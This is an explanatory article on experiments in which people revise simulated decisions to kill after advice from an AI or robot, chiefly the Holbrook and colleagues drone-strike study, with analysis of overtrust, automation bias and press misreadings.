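# Experiments in which people reverse simulated decisions to kill on the advice of an AI

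## What the experiments test and the terms they use

Since the early 2020s, a handful of psychologists, political scientists and legal scholars have run experiments on how people use advice from artificial intelligence (AI) when deciding whether to kill. In these fully simulated scenarios, a participant judges whether a target is an enemy or whether a strike should go ahead, and an AI gives a recommendation that the participant may follow or ignore. The researchers want to know how often people defer to the recommendation and whether they were right to.

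Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In one version, the participant sits facing a wall, about two metres from a life-size humanoid robot. After a simulated drone reaches its destination, eight grey aerial images of buildings appear one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Four are marked with a checkmark, for enemy fighters, and four with a tilde, for civilian allies. One of the images then reappears without its symbol and stays in view. The participant has to recall which symbol it had, answers "enemy" or "ally", and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.

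The robot then agrees or disagrees with the participant's answer, and the participant answers a second time and rates their confidence again. The robot comments once more. Finally the participant either launches a missile, which triggers an animation of the site exploding, or withdraws. Nobody tells the participant whether the answer was right before the next of the twelve destinations comes up. At the start, the robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and had stressed that the decisions belonged to the participant. But it cannot process images at all. Unknown to the participant, it disagrees in half of the trials, regardless of the correct answer.

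### Why researchers ask

Armed forces already use software that helps to pick targets, such as the American Maven Smart System and the Israeli programs Gospel and Lavender, and their policies rely on a person who can refuse what the software proposes. The US Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles combine judgement and care with clear human responsibility, according to a comparison in The Cove, an Australian Army website. The American phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law that would partly define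 it by requiring systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets.

An army could meet all of those conditions and still have an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude from accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems that a "human in the loop" (a person who supervises the machine or approves its output) cannot prevent every error. Many legal and ethical scholars go further and assume that the person will approve whatever the machine recommends. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often make this claim without evidence and overlook research in which people facing high-risk decisions are reluctant to rely on machines. Earlier experiments could not settle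 which response to expect in armed forces, because most used small American samples and few dealt with military decisions.

### The main studies

Four studies supply most of the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues tested 135 undergraduates in the laboratory and 423 American adults online, who judged whether drone targets were enemies or civilians and mostly reversed themselves when a robot disagreed. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, who judged whether an aircraft was their own military's or an adversary's. Willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell as people's background in the subject increased. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and found them less easily misled than civilians of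 similar age and education. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closest to real conditions. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they built a replica of a working military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on strike decisions, finding that participants leaned towards distrust.

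In the drone and aircraft experiments, participants make a judgment, receive advice, and then judge again. Each person serves as their own comparison, because the researchers have recorded the person's answer without the advice. The drawback is that participants commit themselves before they see the recommendation, whereas an officer working with target-recommending software typically sees the recommendation first. Answering first may already reduce reliance somewhat, since Holbrook and colleagues suggest deliberation before the advice as a possible remedy for excessive reliance.

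The Israeli experiment, as Shereshevsky describes it, instead mainly compares people who received information from human intelligence officers with people who received it from a computer system, and measures how willing each group was to approve the strike.

The tasks also differ in how close they come to killing. In the drone simulation, the participant chooses whether to fire. The aircraft task ends when the participant labels an aircraft "friendly" or "enemy", without anyone firing.

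### The terms

Threat identification means judging whether a target is an enemy rather than a civilian or a friendly force. It precedes the decision to use force, and Holbrook and colleagues record the two separately because a participant may call a target an enemy and still decline to shoot.

A decision aid is a person, program or robot that gives a recommendation the decider may accept or reject. Military writers usually call a software aid a decision-support system. In the aircraft experiments, both the human analyst and the algorithm are decision aids.

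Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its real performance warrants. A person can overtrust a machine without reasoning badly, because the definition does not depend on what the person had reason to believe about the machine. Holbrook and colleagues define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach one's goals when one is uncertain and has something to lose. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from changes in participants' answers and from how intelligent participants judged the robot to be.

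Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It overlaps heavily with overtrust, and which term researchers use depends mostly on their discipline. Holbrook and colleagues, who study human–robot interaction, write of overtrust, while the political scientists write of automation bias. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, "automation bias" also appears in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, and in the draft text of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

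Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that is worth considering and would have improved the decision. Both algorithm aversion and over-reliance on automation can lead to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air-defence missile contributed to three deaths, after an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues contrast this with the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

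It is tempting to treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as two ends of one scale, so that less of one means more of the other. But a person can follow wrong advice on Monday and refuse right advice on Tuesday. Kahn and colleagues therefore count them separately. They take the cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer and sort them like this:

| | Participant switches to the AI's answer | Participant keeps the first answer |
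|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The AI was wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The labels are slightly stronger than the counts justify. One mistaken switch doesn't establish a tendency, and a participant who keeps a wrong answer may simply feel sure of it and have nothing against algorithms, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. In the Israeli experiment, "aversion" instead means that people approved strikes less readily when the information came from the computer system than when it came from intelligence officers. That difference could exist even if nobody refused correct advice.

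An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an operator fires on an airliner because the program labelled it hostile. An error of omission is missing something the machine did not flag, as when an operator overlooks an ambulance beside the target because no warning appeared. These experiments measure almost only errors of commission. The drone simulation always gives an opinion, and in the aircraft task the participants who got no advice gave one answer and moved on, so nobody could make a mistake by waiting for an alert that never came. A low automation bias score on such a task is therefore no evidence that the same person would notice what the software left out.

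### Three separate questions

These experiments can test whether advice changes people's answers, whether it makes the answers worse, and whether advice from an AI moves people more than the same advice from a person. Press reports and some of the scholarly debate conflate these questions, but each needs its own comparison, and a study can test one without testing the others.

Researchers measure the effect of advice by how often a person's second answer differs from the first, and they report this in two ways. The reversal rate is the share of cases in which a person changes the first answer after the adviser has disagreed with it. The switching rate is the share of all advised cases in which a person changes the first answer, whether the adviser agreed or not. Suppose an adviser disagrees half of the time, and people change their answer in 60% of those disagreements but never when the adviser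 agrees. The reversal rate is then 60% and the switching rate 30%, for the same behaviour. Holbrook and colleagues mainly report reversals, and Horowitz and Kahn report switching, so comparing their headline percentages directly makes Holbrook's participants look more easily swayed than they were.

Some people would change their answer even without advice. Neither design measures this directly, because the drone simulation has no trials without advice and the aircraft task doesn't let participants who received no advice answer a second time. The closest substitute is the trials in which the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer.

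Whether the changes do harm depends on how good the adviser is compared with the person. Take someone who is right in seven cases out of ten, and an adviser whose disagreements are random. When the adviser disagrees, the person is still right seven times in ten, so giving way every time would cut accuracy from 70% to 30%. Giving way in half of the disagreements, with no sense of which ones, would bring it to 50%. More generally, if *p* is the person's initial accuracy and *r* the reversal rate, and if reversals fall evenly on right and wrong first answers, accuracy after a random disagreement is

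*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

For anyone who starts out better than a coin toss, every increase in *r* lowers that figure. If the adviser were right nine times in ten and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's own, the same readiness to reverse would raise accuracy. Judging whether a high reversal rate is good or bad therefore requires knowing how reliable the advice was and having a correct answer to score against. The drone and aircraft tasks were designed to have a correct answer, but a decision about how many civilian deaths a strike could justify may not have one.

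The drone simulation has no human adviser, so it cannot compare the influence of an AI with that of a person. Holbrook and colleagues vary the machine, which is either a physical robot or a projected one, and either a humanoid or a plain device with a camera. Their results can show that people yielded to a machine, but not that they did so because it was a machine. People who are unsure often yield to one another too. Holbrook and colleagues accept that this is uncontroversial, but they were struck by how often their participants yielded, given the simulated stakes.

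Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task includes the missing comparison between AI and human advice. Advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the descriptions were otherwise identical. Either adviser could have "undergone extensive testing and training" or still be undergoing it, and either could be right or wrong. Because participants were randomly assigned a version, a difference in how often they switched after AI advice and after human advice can be attributed to the label. The Israeli experiment also compares an AI with people, so the aversion it found is relative. Soldiers could approve fewer strikes based on a computer's information than on an intelligence officer's and still rely heavily on both.

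## The drone-strike simulation and its results

The drone simulation is essentially a memory test. Participants can tell a building full of fighters from one full of civilians only by the symbol on the aerial image, and the symbol has disappeared by the time they have to answer. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model how armed forces classify images or identify targets, and they concede that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". They chose the drone story to give participants a sense of grave stakes. They were studying the general question of how readily people adopt a machine's recommendation when they are unsure of their own answer and cannot find out who is right. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

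### Before the first trial

The researchers first showed participants a slideshow that explained the task and was meant to engage them emotionally. It included pictures of innocent civilians, including children, a drone firing a missile, and the devastation after a drone strike. Participants learned that some of the twelve destinations held violent enemies, such as members of the extremist group ISIS, and others held civilian allies. The researchers urged everyone to treat the task as seriously as possible.

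The researchers told participants that enemies left alive would go on to harm and kill civilians, so withdrawing from an enemy site would cost innocent lives, just as bombing an allied one would. Without this rule, a participant who disliked killing could have withdrawn twelve times with a clear conscience, regardless of the robot's advice.

The robot then explained the task aloud. In the laboratory, participants wore a small microphone and could answer its questions ("Does that make sense?") with yes or no. Speech-recognition software, not a human operator, selected the robot's replies. The robot admitted that it could make mistakes and claimed that its software was separate from the software displaying the images. Without that claim, participants might have suspected that it had access to the answers. They also did one practice trial, in which the robot always agreed with them.

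Participants were warned that the AI was fallible, but this was a mild warning, since even very good advisers are fallible. Nobody hinted that the AI's advice had no connection with the images.

### One trial, step by step

The eight images appear one after another without gaps, over 5.2 seconds. In the laboratory, each image measured 55 by 45 centimetres on the wall, and the robot turned towards them as if it were watching. The image shown again afterwards is never one of the first two or last two, which are the items people usually remember best from a list.

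Participants can look at the unmarked image for as long as they like before giving their first answer and confidence rating. Looking longer can help them remember, but the image contains no further clues.

The robot then responded to the participant's answer. It might agree that the image had an enemy checkmark, or object that it had an ally symbol. The researchers had fixed the order of agreements and disagreements in advance, and the computer shuffled the images. The software repeated or contradicted the participant's answer without trying to identify the symbol.

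Across the twelve trials, the robot is therefore right half the time, no better than chance, but when it disagrees with the participant, it is right only if the participant is wrong.

The participant then identifies the target again and gives a second confidence rating, having seen no new evidence except the robot's opinion. The robot speaks a second time and never changes its verdict. It might tell a participant who has held out, "I still think these are allies", or thank one who has given way for changing their mind. Finally, the participant launches the missile or withdraws. The researchers also scripted a protest for the robot to make if a participant withdrew from a target that both had called an enemy.

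Holbrook and colleagues gave participants no feedback on accuracy, to imitate decisions whose outcome nobody knows at the time, such as emergency triage and judgements of other people's intentions. Without feedback, participants also cannot learn from experience that the robot's advice is useless, because they can observe only how often it disagrees with them.

The researchers used pilot tests to adjust the difficulty so that participants would be unsure enough to have reason to listen to the robot but confident enough to have reason to resist it. Colin Holbrook called the task "doable but hard" in UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release from the University of California, Merced, where the team ran the laboratory sessions. Participants' confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 on the scale from 0 to 100 in both experiments. More memorable images would probably have produced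 fewer reversals, so the reversal rates are not a fixed measure of how much people defer to machines.

### The two samples

Experiment 1 took place in the laboratory, with undergraduates who received course credit. The researchers had registered a target of 100 participants in advance but tested 145, because delays to another study gave them extra time. They excluded ten sessions with technical faults, which left 135 participants with an average age of 21. Nearly four in five were women. Sixty-six participants sat opposite the physical robot, which was 1.75 metres tall with moving arms and a projected face. The other 69 saw the same humanoid as a life-size projection.

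Exceeding the registered sample size hardly matters here, because the robot's disagreement had such a large effect that 100 students would have been enough to detect it. With a smaller effect, it could be a way of fishing for a significant result.

For Experiment 2, the team moved the task online and recruited American adults through Prolific, which pays research participants. The final sample of 423 had an average age of 42, and 43% were women. Of these, 146 were advised by the animated humanoid from the first experiment, 139 by a box-like, camera-equipped device that spoke the same lines, and 138 by the same box with its verdicts given only as text. The researchers kept only people who said they had taken the task seriously. That is sensible for an online study, but it means the sample's seriousness is partly a result of the selection.

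### How often participants gave way

With twelve trials per person and disagreement in half of them, Experiment 1 produced 810 disagreements and Experiment 2 produced 2,538. The main results were as follows:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct, all trials | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
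| Decision to kill reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Second identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Almost nobody changed an answer that the robot had agreed with, so it is hard to attribute the reversals to fickleness alone. The robot's agreement may have stopped some people from changing their answers, so the 1.2% and 2.2% probably understate how often people would change their minds without any advice. But even if the true figure were several times higher, it would account for only a small part of the reversals after disagreement.

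The switching rates, which are the figures to compare with the aircraft experiments, are roughly 30% in Experiment 1 and 35% in Experiment 2.

The researchers count a decision to kill as reversed when a participant's final action does not match the one implied by their first identification. Answering "enemy" implied firing a missile, and answering "ally" implied withdrawing. The term "reversed" is misleading because participants decided whether to fire only once per trial, at the end, so they had no earlier decision to reverse.

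This measure therefore counts both participants who give in to the robot and act accordingly and participants who insist throughout that the target is an enemy but cannot bring themselves to shoot. In Experiment 1, the rate for decisions to kill is 3.6 percentage points higher than the rate for identifications, so in at least that share of the disagreements, participants kept their original label and acted against it. Some may have lost their nerve, and others may have yielded to the robot's second comment. The trials in which the robot agreed provide a baseline for identifications. Holbrook and colleagues give no such percentage for decisions to kill, although their statistical model also shows a very large difference between agreement and disagreement for those decisions.

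The online participants reversed more often than the students. The robots cannot explain this, because the animated humanoid appeared in both experiments, and online it led to reversals in 67.9% of disagreements, within three points of the rates for the two boxes. The possible causes that remain are the participants, who were older and less accurate online, and the setting, since they worked on screens of every size without a researcher in the room. Holbrook and colleagues do not test the difference between the two experiments, and they could not have isolated a cause because so many things changed at once.

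### "Enemy" answers gave way more easily than "ally" answers

Participants were more willing to reverse an answer of "enemy" than an answer of "ally". The researchers had not predicted this difference and treated the analysis as exploratory, but it appeared in both the laboratory and online experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Holbrook and colleagues used a multilevel model, a type of regression that does not treat one person's twelve answers as independent. The coefficient for the first answer was 0.49 in Experiment 1 and 0.45 in Experiment 2. The article does not state the scale, but for a yes-or-no outcome such coefficients are normally log-odds. If these are log-odds, the odds of reversal were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "ally" in both experiments. For decisions to kill, they were about 2.1 and 2.3 times as high.

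If participants first answered "enemy" and "ally" equally often, then in Experiment 1 they would have reversed about 64% of their "enemy" answers and 52% of their "ally" answers when the robot disagreed. In Experiment 2, the figures would be about 72% and 62%. These percentages are a rough conversion from the odds ratios and do not come from the article.

The researchers take the asymmetry as a sign that participants were engaged and reluctant to simulate killing. They suggest that people making real decisions may also be less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to hold back. The first interpretation is plausible, particularly because participants leaned towards sparing targets even though the rules treated sparing an enemy and bombing an ally as equally bad. The asymmetry is also larger for decisions to kill than for identifications, as one would expect if some people who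 had identified a target as an enemy were reluctant to fire.

The suggestion about real decisions deserves more caution, because reluctance to kill made the robot's advice less effective at persuading people to kill but left it with a great deal of influence. By the same rough conversion, participants who first called a target civilian and then heard the robot disagree launched the missile in a little over half of the cases.

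### What the reversals did to accuracy

How much accuracy participants lost by reversing their decisions depends on which answers they gave up. Someone who abandons mostly wrong answers loses little accuracy and may even gain some.

The earlier formula for accuracy after a random disagreement took reversals to fall evenly on right and wrong answers. To separate the two, let *p* again be the share of first answers that were right, *s_c* the share of right answers that participants reversed when the robot disagreed, and *s_w* the share of wrong answers that they reversed. The final accuracy is then

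*p*(1 − *s_c*) + (1 − *p*)*s_w*.

Holbrook and colleagues do not report *s_c* and *s_w* as percentages, but their published figures are enough to work them out, on one assumption. The overall reversal rate is *r* = *p s_c* + (1 − *p*)*s_w*. Subtracting the final accuracy *a* from it removes *s_w* and leaves

*s_c* = ½[1 + (*r* − *a*)/*p*].

This assumes that first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were across all trials. That should be close to true, because the computer shuffled the images and the robot disagreed on a schedule that did not depend on the answers.

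For Experiment 1, *p* = 0.721, *r* = 0.583 and *a* = 0.538 imply that participants reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. If the assumption is slightly off and first accuracy in those trials was anywhere from 70% to 75%, the first figure barely changes and the second lies between 70% and 74%.

Participants could therefore tell, to some extent, which of their answers to keep. Their final accuracy was 53.8%, whereas it would have been 46%, below chance, if they had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate of 58.3%. Holbrook and colleagues likewise report that participants were more inclined to reverse when their first answer had been wrong, and that those who kept their answers had been more confident in them initially. But this ability prevented only about 7 of the 26 percentage points of accuracy loss that indiscriminate reversal would have caused.

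Experiment 2 does not fit together so neatly. Reversing right and wrong answers equally, at 67.3%, would have brought accuracy from 65.0% down to about 45%. The reported figure is 41.3%, which is lower still. Taken at face value, it means that participants gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Out of every 100 disagreements, the published percentages imply the following:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
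|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | 33.8 | 19.5 |
| Right answer reversed | 38.3 | 45.5 |
| Wrong answer reversed | 20.0 | 21.8 |
| Wrong answer kept | 7.9 | 13.2 |

On these numbers, the online participants reversed 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones. Yet Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite for this experiment. In their regression, the odds of reversing a wrong answer were about twice the odds of reversing a right one, much as in Experiment 1.

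Chance differences in the accuracy of first answers cannot reconcile the numbers. To average 65%, first answers would have to have been right more than 75% of the time in the trials with disagreement and less than 55% of the time in the trials with agreement. That gap is too large to arise by chance with shuffled images and more than 2,500 trials of each kind. A mistake in the reversal rate is also unlikely, since the separate rates for the three robots (67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1%) average to the reported 67.3%. The numbers could be reconciled if the most accurate participants were by far the most easily swayed, though nothing in the article suggests this. In that case, a regression that partly compares each person's answers with their own other answers could show the opposite relationship from the raw totals.

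If participants had reversed wrong answers at the odds the regression implies, their final accuracy would have been about 52%, not the reported 41.3%. The same calculation for Experiment 1 gives almost exactly the reported accuracy. A one-digit misprint seems unlikely because the article also gives the decline as 23.7 points and later describes a loss of around 20 points in both experiments, which fits 41.3% better than 52%. The article does not explain the discrepancy, but the data are publicly archived, and counting the right and wrong answers in the trials with disagreement could resolve it.

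Until someone does, the 41.3% is the least secure of the main results. The direction of the effect is not in doubt, because even at 52% the online participants would have lost 13 points by listening to the robot. But the stronger claim, that bad advice left them doing clearly worse than chance, rests on this one number.

### Two misreadings in press accounts

In Experiment 2, participants reversed 67.3% of the identifications that the robot disputed, or about four of the six disagreements that each person faced. In Experiment 1, they reversed 58.3%. These are percentages of disputed identifications, not of people, so UC Merced's press release is wrong when it opens by saying that about two-thirds of people in the study let a robot change their minds. Further down, it correctly says that subjects changed their minds about two-thirds "of the time".

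The average reversal rate is compatible with both readings, but they describe very different groups of people. If two-thirds of the participants gave way and the rest never did, an army could try to select operators from the remaining third. If everyone gave way in two-thirds of the cases, no such group would exist. In Experiment 2, the share of participants who gave way at least once could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. It was probably near the top of that range, because if all participants had been equally likely to reverse in every disagreement, only about one in 800 would have held out all six times. People differ, so more than that probably held out, but the article does not report how the reversals were spread across participants.

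The other misreading is that accuracy dropped across all final choices. It dropped only in the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, participants kept nearly all of their answers, and their accuracy stayed about the same. The press release omitted this distinction when it said that first choices were right about 70% of the time and that final choices "fell to about 50%" after the robot's advice. Lab Manager, a trade magazine for laboratory managers, reprinted the sentence. Holbrook and colleagues make the mistake easier in their discussion, where they attribute a loss of about 20% to random feedback without repeating that it applies to disagreements.

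Averaged over the two halves, final accuracy was about 63% in Experiment 1, down from 72%, and about 53% in Experiment 2, down from 65%, if the 41.3% is correct. This overall loss of 9 to 12 percentage points depends on how often the adviser disagrees, which the researchers set at half of the trials. If a robot disagreed at random in one trial out of ten and people reversed at the same rate as the students did, overall accuracy would fall by less than two points. People might reverse at a different rate, however, because they may give more weight to objections from an adviser that rarely disagrees.

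## Why participants followed the robot

Alan Wagner, a roboticist and co-author of the drone study, had already seen people follow an unreliable robot during what they thought was a fire. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, his 2016 paper with Robinette, Li and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a robot guided 26 participants to a room, and did so badly for half of them. Artificial smoke then set off the alarm, and all 26 followed the robot's directions away from the marked doorway they had entered through. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

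Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports the researchers' guess that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Wagner also remarked there that people seem to believe such systems know more about the world than the systems actually do. Obedience and belief in the robot's competence would produce the same behaviour in a smoky hallway, and one purpose of the surveys in the drone study was to distinguish between them.

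Staged emergencies are also hard to run. Wagner (2021) explains in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that participants may panic and get hurt if the fire is convincing, but their behaviour means little if it isn't. On a campus, people soon hear that the fire is fake. Simulations avoid these problems, but people may behave differently in them. In one virtual evacuation, 75% of participants followed a robot that offered to lead them out. That fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, to 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and to under 12% if both were true. An earlier mistake therefore made participants less likely to follow the robot in the simulation, although it had made no difference in the staged emergency with smoke.

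### A body in the room

Previous research suggested that a physical robot would sway people more than an image of one. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, for example, people were more willing to throw books in the trash at a robot's suggestion when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. In Experiment 1, Holbrook and colleagues therefore compared students who faced the physical humanoid with students who saw a projection of it that spoke the same lines and made the same gestures.

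The researchers found no significant difference in reversals between students who faced the physical robot and those who did not. They do not report separate reversal rates for the two groups, but their regression allows a rough estimate. Its coefficients fit the published percentages only if the model predicts whether people *kept* their answer and uses the disagreements as its baseline. On that reading, students facing the physical robot reversed about five percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 points less often to about 18 points more often. The study could therefore have missed a moderate effect of physical presence. But physical presence clearly wasn't necessary for people to reverse their decisions, since the online participants saw only a screen and reversed more often than the students did.

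### Shape and speech

The team suspected that the humanoid's expressive face and gestures had masked any effect of its physical presence, so in Experiment 2 they varied how humanlike the robot was. Participants then rated the robot on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Talking humanoid | Talking machine | Text-only machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 67.9% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
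| Rated intelligence | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.97 |
| Rated human-likeness | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.30 |
| Rated aliveness | 3.08 | 3.08 | 2.78 |

The differences in reversals are small. The humanoid and the text-only machine differed by one reversal for every six participants, each of whom faced six disagreements.

Any difference in how often participants followed the machines has little to do with shape. Participants followed the talking machine, which had no face or arms, at least as often as the humanoid. Responsive speech is the likelier cause, because both robots responded aloud to participants' choices, while the text-only machine did not react. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, likewise found that people in a simulated emergency were more inclined to follow a robot that explained its directions. But the drone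 experiment cannot separate the effect of hearing a voice from that of getting a response or hearing an objection twice. The text-only machine also explained the task aloud at the start, which weakened the contrast.

Even the small effect on identifications is less certain than it appears. Holbrook and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but they tested whether the gap in reversal rates between disagreement and agreement trials differed from robot to robot. That gap can widen because people reverse more often when the robot disagrees or less often when it agrees. If the coefficients for Experiment 1 mean what they seem to mean, reversal rates after a disagreement did not differ significantly between the text-only machine and either talking robot (*p* = 0.33 for the humanoid and 0.24 for the talking machine). The significant result would then come mostly from the agreement trials,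 in which people changed only about 56 answers in the whole experiment and did so more often with the text-only machine.

The evidence on decisions to kill is a little better. On the same reading, the odds that participants reversed their decision after a disagreement were about 1.4 times as high with either talking robot as with the text-only machine, a difference of roughly seven percentage points in the reversal rate. Both differences are only just significant (*p* = 0.048 and 0.044). They are almost identical for the humanoid and the talking box, which again suggests that speech mattered more than the robot's shape.

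Participants may also have seen less difference between the robots than the researchers intended. They rated the humanoid only 0.3 points more humanlike than a box with a text display. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people need mental effort to avoid treating machines as humanlike, and that the memory task may have left participants with little capacity for it. They also suggest that a machine with cameras seems well suited to classifying images, whereas a face and gestures might matter more in a task such as judging someone's intentions.

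Later work from Holbrook's laboratory suggests that human shape matters more. Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* that people were less willing to trust a nonhumanoid robot with their valuables, passwords, pets or children. However, the study recorded only what people said they would be willing to do.

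*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality emergency built by the same laboratory. A robot gets lost twice while showing the participant round a university building. When a gunman attacks, the robot gives a series of bad recommendations, ending with an attempt to lead the participant past nearby exits towards the shooter. Participants learn beforehand that they may leave the robot and use any exit, so those who follow it probably do not think the simulation requires them to. For comparison, some participants get a robot that announces the emergency and switches itself off.

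According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, an undated profile of the laboratory, the team found people significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. In one study, more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because the robot told them to stay. The profile does not give the rate at which people followed each type of robot, so readers cannot tell whether shape had a larger effect than in the drone task. The laboratory does not appear to have published a repeat of the drone task.

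### Belief in the robot's ability

Whether participants followed the robot depended much more on how intelligent they thought it was than on how it looked. After the last trial, they rated its intelligence on a standard questionnaire about social robots, which uses opposed pairs such as "incompetent" and "competent". The average rating was close to 4 out of 5 in both experiments, and people who gave higher ratings reversed their decisions more often when the robot disagreed.

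Participants who rated the robot one standard deviation higher (about 0.7 points) had odds of reversing their decision about 1.7 times as high in Experiment 1 and 1.9 times as high in Experiment 2. Roughly, this means a student who rated the robot one standard deviation below average would have reversed in about 45% of disagreements, and one who rated it one standard deviation above average in about 71%. For online participants, the figures would be 52% and 79%. So even people with a fairly low opinion of the robot reversed their decisions in about half of disagreements.

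This may help explain why the robot's physical presence made so little difference. Students rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent than the projection (4.09 against 3.86). If ratings and reversals were related in the same way here, that difference would add only about five percentage points to the reversal rate, too few to detect reliably among 135 people.

Because a general rating of intelligence could partly reflect the robot's charm, the researchers also asked participants in Experiment 2 to rate how good they and the robot were at this particular task, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). Participants gave the robot 3.78 on average, close to "good", and themselves 2.85, just under "fair". In fact, they were more accurate than the robot, which answered at random. The more a participant rated the robot above themselves, the more often they deferred to it.

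### Doubt about one's own answer

Participants reversed their decisions mainly when they were unsure. In Experiment 1, when the robot disagreed with them, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 for the decisions they reversed and 66 for those they kept. In Experiment 2, the averages were 50 and 67. These averages compare answers rather than people, since the same person could reverse their decision on one image and keep it on the next.

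Giving way did not make participants much surer. In Experiment 1, their confidence in the new answer was 48, practically what it had been in the old one, and in Experiment 2 it rose by four points to 54. They seem to have exchanged one doubtful answer for another. (The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so 48 does not mean that they thought the new answer more likely wrong than right.)

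Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed lost 9.5 points of confidence in Experiment 1 and 8.4 in Experiment 2. When the robot agreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments. This gain was as unfounded as the reversals, because the robot's agreement was also random. The gain does not appear in the reversal rate or the accuracy figures, but an operator who feels surer for no good reason might be less inclined to check a target again.

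### Trust or obedience

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants changed their answers at least partly because they believed the robot was competent. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent yielded to it more often and gained more confidence when it agreed with them. Simple deference to authority would not explain either finding. The researchers do not rule out other motives.

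Believing that the robot was intelligent may not have caused participants to follow it. They rated the robot after twelve trials in which they had already followed or defied it, so the reversals may have produced the ratings. Someone who had given way five times had a reason to decide that the robot must be clever. Alternatively, another trait may have produced both. Participants who found the robot intelligent also tended to find it likeable, and an obliging person might rate a robot generously and avoid contradicting it. Because nobody randomly assigned participants to think well or badly of the robot, the correlation between ratings and reversals does not show which explanation is correct.

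The confidence results are less consistent than the reversals. Among students who kept their decisions, those who thought the robot more intelligent lost more confidence, as the competence account predicts, but the researchers did not find this online. Among participants who reversed their decisions, higher intelligence ratings went with a gain in confidence online but not in the laboratory. People who kept their decisions lost more confidence when the humanoid disagreed with them than when the text-only machine did (10.6 points versus 7.1), but those who reversed gained less with the humanoid (2.6 points versus 6.8). This pattern would be expected if the humanoid made disagreement uncomfortable without being more convincing.

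People can comply with a robot they don't trust. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made strange requests, some of which involved damaging property or leaking information. Participants found the erratic robot less trustworthy but were no less willing to do what it asked.

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) tested obedience more directly in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*. Their participants searched radar images for hostile vehicles, and a coach urged them to continue whenever they asked to stop practising. People complied with a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a human one. The robot's physical presence and human likeness had only weak effects. Obedience to robots may therefore not depend much on either, so their small effects in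 the drone study are not evidence against obedience.

The robot's second comment came after participants had given their second identification, so it cannot have caused them to reverse that identification in the same trial. At most, they may have learned from earlier trials that the robot would keep arguing. The text-only machine did not argue or thank anyone, yet people reversed their identifications almost as often with it as with the talking robots. Spoken pressure can therefore account for only a small part of those reversals, though it may have contributed more to the decisions to kill, which participants made just after the second comment.

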